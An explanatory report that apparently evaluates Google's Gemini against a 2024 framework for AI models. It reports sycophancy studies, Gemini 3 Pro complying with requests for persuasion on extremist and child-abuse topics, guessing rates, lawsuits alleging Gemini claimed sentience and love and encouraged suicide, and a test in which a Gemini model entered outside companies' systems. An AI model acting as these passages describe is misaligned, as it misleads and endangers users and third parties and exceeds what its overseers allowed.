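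Google separates decisions about models from decisions about products. According to its *Progress Report*, Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves the release of each model. Applications built on the models go through a central review by risk experts and through other forums for particular kinds of product. This division matters because most of the 2024 report is about the finished assistant. The product reviews would probably cover rules on how long Gemini remembers a conversation or whether it may phone a restaurant.

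The Responsibility and Safety Council also evaluates research and projects against Google's AI principles. Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief operating officer, and King chair the council, according to the laboratory's *Responsibility & Safety* page. King's position is the clearest way for the report's ideas to influence the company's decisions. The AGI Futures Council, made up of senior Google managers and board members of its parent company, Alphabet, advises on the long-term effects of more general AI.

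Outsiders contribute evidence to these decisions. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google selected independent groups, which chose their own methods and tested a similar, earlier version. Google says their findings informed its judgement on whether Gemini 3 Pro had reached a critical level. Google made the final decision itself, which is the arrangement Lange warns against in the argument about conflicts of interest. The *Progress Report* does not name the members of the Launch Review forum or give an example of a release that the forum refused.

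## How Gemini has behaved by the report's standards

Google acknowledges in its guidelines that Gemini will sometimes break them, so a reviewer also needs evidence of what the assistant does in practice. That evidence comes from independent tests, lawsuits and an incident during a test, and covers several versions of Gemini. Google DeepMind's model cards for Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon are less than a year apart, with cards for at least six other Gemini models in between. Of the test results discussed here, only the figures on guessing cover Gemini 4.

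### Agreeing too readily

In *The Granularity Gap*, independent researcher Keough (2026) tested eight versions of Gemini for sycophancy between October 2025 and January 2026. He used 350 prompts that invite a model to agree when it shouldn't. In some, the user backs up a false statement with bad arithmetic or a claim of expertise. In others, the user wants approval for something unethical or praise for being clever. Gemini 3 Pro Preview then scored 8,830 replies on a scale from 1 (a neutral reply or suitable refusal) to 5 (enthusiastic agreement).

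| | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average sycophancy score with no extra instructions | 1.87 | 2.65 | about 2.0 |
| Correlation between sycophancy and inaccuracy | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.50 |

The Gemini 3 score in the first row follows from Keough's average of 2.22 for all eight versions. *Google Gemini sycophancy performance across models* (2026) records that Google claimed "reduced sycophancy" when it launched Gemini 3. Gemini 3 was less sycophantic than Gemini 2.5, but did no better than Gemini 2.0. A flattering reply from Gemini 3 was also a stronger sign that the facts were wrong.

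Gemini was most sycophantic toward users who demanded praise, with an average sycophancy score of 3.27, compared with 1.72 for requests for help with something unethical. A test that records only whether a model refuses will miss much of this sycophancy, because models don't normally refuse requests for praise. In Keough's data, whether the model refused or complied explained only 29% of the variation in sycophancy scores.

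A short instruction to put truth ahead of agreement cut the average score from 2.21 to 1.16, and the score for demands for praise from 3.27 to 1.28. A longer instruction, with steps for the model to reason through, helped less. Every prompt was designed to elicit undue agreement, so an assistant that contradicted every user would have done well. The results therefore don't show whether the instruction would make Gemini disagree with users who are right.

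The scoring has obvious weaknesses. The Gemini model that judged the replies was also one of the eight under test, and it received the best score. Keough checked its scores against those of DeepSeek V3, a model from another company, which was more lenient on average, so there is no clear sign that the judge favored Gemini models. His human check is weaker, because he was one of the five raters and three of the five were members of his family. The comparison between generations is therefore more reliable than the scores.

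How Gemini compares with rivals depends on the version and the test. Stocktwits reported that a Stanford and Carnegie Mellon study of 11 models ranked Gemini 1.5 as the least sycophantic. In April 2026, Wizwand's leaderboard *Sycophancy detection on SYCON-Bench raw n=100* (2026) listed sycophancy rates of 68% for Gemini 3 Flash, 53% for both Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and 34% for the older GPT-4o. With 100 test items, each rate could easily be off by nine or ten points, but that is too little to explain why Gemini 3 Flash's rate was twice GPT-4o's.

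Results can also differ between a model and the app built on it. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compares replies that four models, including Gemini 3 Flash, gave through their ordinary user interfaces and their developer interfaces. The prompts were posts by people whom an online community had judged to be in the wrong, and another model checked whether each reply validated the writer, avoided plain advice or accepted the writer's account of events. The results differed between the two interfaces, so a reviewer who wants to know how Gemini treats its users should test the app.

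Google said in April 2026 that it had trained Gemini not to reinforce false beliefs. Keough had stopped collecting replies more than three months earlier, so his study can't show whether that training worked.

An assistant can also be too obliging towards users who want to harm other people. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether recent models would follow requests to persuade people on subjects such as radicalisation and child sexual abuse. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models almost never complied. Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request, without the researchers needing any tricks to get round its safeguards.

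This result doesn't necessarily contradict Google's finding that Gemini 3 Pro did not reach even the alert threshold for harmful manipulation. Google mainly measured how well the model could change people's minds, while Kowal and colleagues measured whether it would try. A model can be willing to write propaganda without being unusually good at it, and that willingness is bad enough for the families of people who might read the propaganda.

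### How often Gemini guesses

Gemini's best results concern a different habit, which is giving a wrong answer instead of admitting ignorance. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests how well models recall facts in business, health, law, science and other fields. The company, which compares AI models, calls one of its measures the "hallucination rate":

$$\text{hallucination rate}=\frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers}+\text{partial answers}+\text{questions not attempted}}$$

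This fraction excludes correct answers, so Gemini 4 Carbon's rate of 11% means that, of the questions it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer to 11% and a partial answer or none to the rest. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate of any model, at 4%.

The overall share of wrong answers can be worked out from a second measure, the net score, which subtracts wrong answers from correct ones. If $a$ is the share of questions that Carbon answers correctly, its net score of 54 gives

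$$a-0.11(1-a)=0.54,\qquad\text{so } a\approx0.59.$$

The table applies the same arithmetic to Claude Fable 5.1, the Anthropic model that answered the most questions correctly.

| Out of 100 questions | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | about 59 | 68 |
| Wrong | about 5 | about 22 |
| Hallucination rate | 11% | about 69% |

Fable 5.1 gives about 9 more correct answers than Carbon and about 17 more wrong ones. If an unanswered question does neither good nor harm, Carbon is the better choice whenever the harm from a wrong answer is more than about half the benefit of a correct one. Wrong answers probably do that much harm for most questions about medicines or tax, but not for trivia questions.

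A low rate is not enough by itself, because a model that refused every question would score 0%. Argon's caution lowers its net score, which is not among the top three, so Argon must answer fewer than half of the questions correctly.

These figures are much better than those for Gemini 3 Flash, which Google released in December 2025. Flash gave a wrong answer to 91% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, according to TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart*, even though it was among the most accurate models at the time. The comparison is rough, because Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy, and Flash is a smaller kind of model. Memorised answers probably don't explain the new scores, since the 86 models tested at the October launch did almost equally well on published and secret questions.

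Artificial Analysis (2025) says it penalises guesses because older tests gave marks for correct answers and took none away for wrong ones. Such tests reward developers whose models attempt every question, as an exam without negative marking rewards students who never leave a blank.

Users can more easily place the right amount of trust in an assistant that admits ignorance. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people relied less on a bad adviser only after they saw it fail, and an assistant that says "I don't know" warns them before that happens. This is evidence for competence trust only. The Gemini models in the privacy tests were good at their tasks but still leaked more than most, which no test of factual recall would have revealed. Tests of factual recall also don't measure how accurately the app reports what it finds on the web.

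### Teenagers and people in crisis

There is less evidence on vulnerable users. Common Sense Media rated Gemini's two versions for young people "High Risk" in September 2025, before Gemini 3 was released. More recently, an independent tester posted *Findings from an independent multi-turn capture-risk evaluation* on Google's developer forum. The tester ran eight models from three companies, including Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, through 14 short scenarios of several turns each.

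In one scenario, every model encouraged a user's compulsive checking. In another, seven of the eight accepted the role of sole support for someone in a crisis, at least under strict scoring, so at least one of the two Gemini models must have done so. Gabriel and colleagues wanted assistants to keep a therapist's emotional distance, and a therapist would normally help such a person find other support. These scenarios come from one tester, and they show what the models say in scripted conversations, not what happens to people afterwards.

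Lawsuits describe what allegedly happened to particular people over weeks or months, which short tests can't do. They are one-sided, because a family's lawyers choose the worst passages from thousands of messages. They also don't show how often such things happen among a billion users.

### The death of Jonathan Gavalas

In March 2026, Joel Gavalas sued Google over the death of his 36-year-old son, Jonathan, who lived in Florida. The father's account begins in August 2025, when Jonathan upgraded to Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Gavalas v Google Gemini Wrongful Death 2026* (2026). The father alleges that Gemini convinced Jonathan that it was a "fully-sentient" superintelligence, that they were deeply in love, and that he had to lead a war to free it from captivity. According to ABA Journal's *Google's AI platform incited man’s death by suicide and ‘mass casualty' attempt*,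 the father also alleges that Gemini persuaded Jonathan that federal investigators were after him and that his father was a foreign intelligence asset.

The lawsuit then describes a mission to stage a "catastrophic accident" near Miami International Airport, as O'Brien (2026) reported for the Associated Press. No such accident occurred. Joel Gavalas alleges that Gemini then urged his son to take his own life, which he did on 2 October 2025. The claims against Google include faulty design, negligence and wrongful death.

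A Google spokesperson replied that Gemini had told Jonathan it was AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline many times. The spokesperson also said that Google designs Gemini "not to encourage real-world violence or suggest self-harm", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*. The article describes the case as apparently the first wrongful death suit over Gemini. Joel Gavalas filed the suit in the federal district court in San Jose, California. His allegations are unproven, and the press accounts from March report no ruling on them.

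The two accounts are more compatible than they first seem. In the father's version, Gemini claimed to be a conscious AI in love with its user, and never pretended to be human. It could have made that claim in the same conversations where it identified itself as AI and gave the user a hotline number. If so, it followed the 2024 report's rule against posing as human but broke the report's rule against claiming thoughts and feelings. Google's reply, as reported, doesn't address the alleged claims of love and consciousness.

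Referring someone to a hotline many times is also weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because it shows only that Gemini repeatedly detected a crisis. A reviewer would want to know what Gemini did in its next reply and whether anything stopped the story from continuing the following day.

### A school computer in North Carolina

The parents of a 13-year-old girl, whom court papers call Emma, sued Google in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Parents Sue Google Over Gemini on School Chromebook* (2026) summarises their allegations. Emma had no history of mental illness. In December 2025 she began to use Gemini heavily on a school laptop, and by March she was exchanging thousands of messages with it a month. Her parents allege that it convinced her she had serious psychological disorders, answered her questions about suicide, advised her on how to hide her distress from her family and helped her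 with a document planning her funeral.

On 17 March, the school's monitoring software detected the document and alerted staff, and her parents intervened. The family alleges that Google's own products never sent an alert. If that is true, an ordinary school filter flagged a danger that the assistant in the conversation had not reported to anyone.

According to Emma's lawyers in EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), she wasn't looking for a companion when Gemini appeared in Google's search engine as part of a feature called AI Mode. They also allege that Google's executives knew the model released that December was their most dangerous yet and rushed it out to catch up with competitors. The family is suing for negligence and defective design, and under a California law on companion chatbots that took effect in 2026.

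That last claim may test a warning by Gabriel and colleagues in the 2024 report that people could become attached to an assistant built for other purposes. The product here was a search tool. If the court accepts that a search feature can be a companion chatbot, developers will have to judge a product by how people use it as well as by what they built it for. The case has since moved from state to federal court, according to Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*. No court had ruled on the allegations when Bot Mutiny described them on 6 November.

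On 1 December, parents from eight states filed a class action in Texas over Gemini in schools. They are asking for an order that Google "eliminate" Gemini from its education products, and are not seeking money, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Schools Lawsuit* (2026), which draws on coverage in the Guardian. They accuse Google of harming young people in pursuit of market share, and say more than 150 million students worldwide use its products at school. Separately, lawmakers including three House Democrats have asked federal agencies to investigate whether Google is preventing schools from limiting students' access to AI.

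Court rulings could set AI safety standards before Congress does (Axios, *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does*, 2026), but courts decide narrower questions than the 2024 report covers. Even if a judge finds that Google isn't liable for a death, perhaps because nobody can prove what caused it, Gemini could still have treated the user in a way that Gabriel and colleagues would call misaligned.

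### Inside other companies' systems

Google confirmed in 2026 that a Gemini model had entered real companies' systems during a test. In September, The Indian Express reported that there were three companies and called the incident the first known breakout by Google's AI. Models from Anthropic and Meta did much the same that year.

### Missing rules and broken rules

The table sorts the cases by the eight failures in Gabriel and colleagues' list and shows whether Google had a published rule that applied to each case. Google has to write a rule where none existed, and find out why its training or safeguards didn't enforce the rule where one failed. The entries for the two families' cases assume that the allegations are true.

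| Case | Most likely failure | Google's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Favours the assistant over the user | Missing: the April 2026 commitment covers false beliefs, not empty praise |
| Persuasion on extreme topics | Favours the user over society | Existed for the app: no threats to child safety or help with dangerous activities |
| Wrong guesses | Harms the user, with no gain to the others | Existed in part: no harmful factual errors |
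| Jonathan Gavalas | Harms the user, with no gain to the others | Missing for claims of love and consciousness, but existed for self-harm and violence |
| Emma | Favours the developer over the user | Unclear |
| Entering companies' systems | Favours the assistant over society | Missing from the published rules for Gemini's agents, which cover its work for users |

Several of these classifications are open to dispute. Flattery counts as favouring the assistant because training rewarded it for approval, which it then pursued at the user's expense. A critic could instead classify it as favouring the developer, because Google also benefits if flattered users come back more often. The same argument applies to wrong guesses if Google trained its models to attempt every question to raise their scores on the older tests. To decide between these readings, a reviewer would need to know which measures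 Google used to choose what to release.

Google might argue that Gemini 3 Pro's persuasive writing broke no rule, because the guidelines apply to the app and Kowal and colleagues tested models, not the app. The app may have filters that the model lacks. Those filters would protect the app's users, but not people who use the same model in another company's product.

The Gavalas case involves both kinds of rule. Google says it designs Gemini not to encourage violence or suggest self-harm, so if his father's account is right, that safeguard failed. But none of Google's published rules forbids Gemini to tell an adult that it loves them, since the persona protections cover only minors. Based on his father's lawsuit, the lack of such a rule may have mattered as much as any failure of the safeguard, because the alleged mission and the suicide both grew out of a story about a conscious AI that needed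 rescuing. The alleged plan near the airport also put strangers at risk, so the case could count as a harm to society.

Emma's case is the hardest to classify. She was young enough for the persona protections, but Google hasn't said when they began, and it announced them a month after the school's alert. She also reached Gemini through a search page, while Google's published guidelines are for the Gemini app. So the rules may have failed, may not have existed yet, or may have applied to a different product. The type of failure also depends on whether Google's executives knowingly released a dangerous model to gain ground on rivals, as has been claimed. If they did, Google put its own interests ahead of its user's. If they didn't know, the case looks more like harm that benefited nobody.

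In the test incident, Gemini pursued its task at the expense of outside companies. One could equally blame the people running the test, who exposed those companies to risk for their own research. Google's safeguards for agents in Chrome would have helped little, because they mainly protect the user, and the companies whose systems Gemini entered were not its users.
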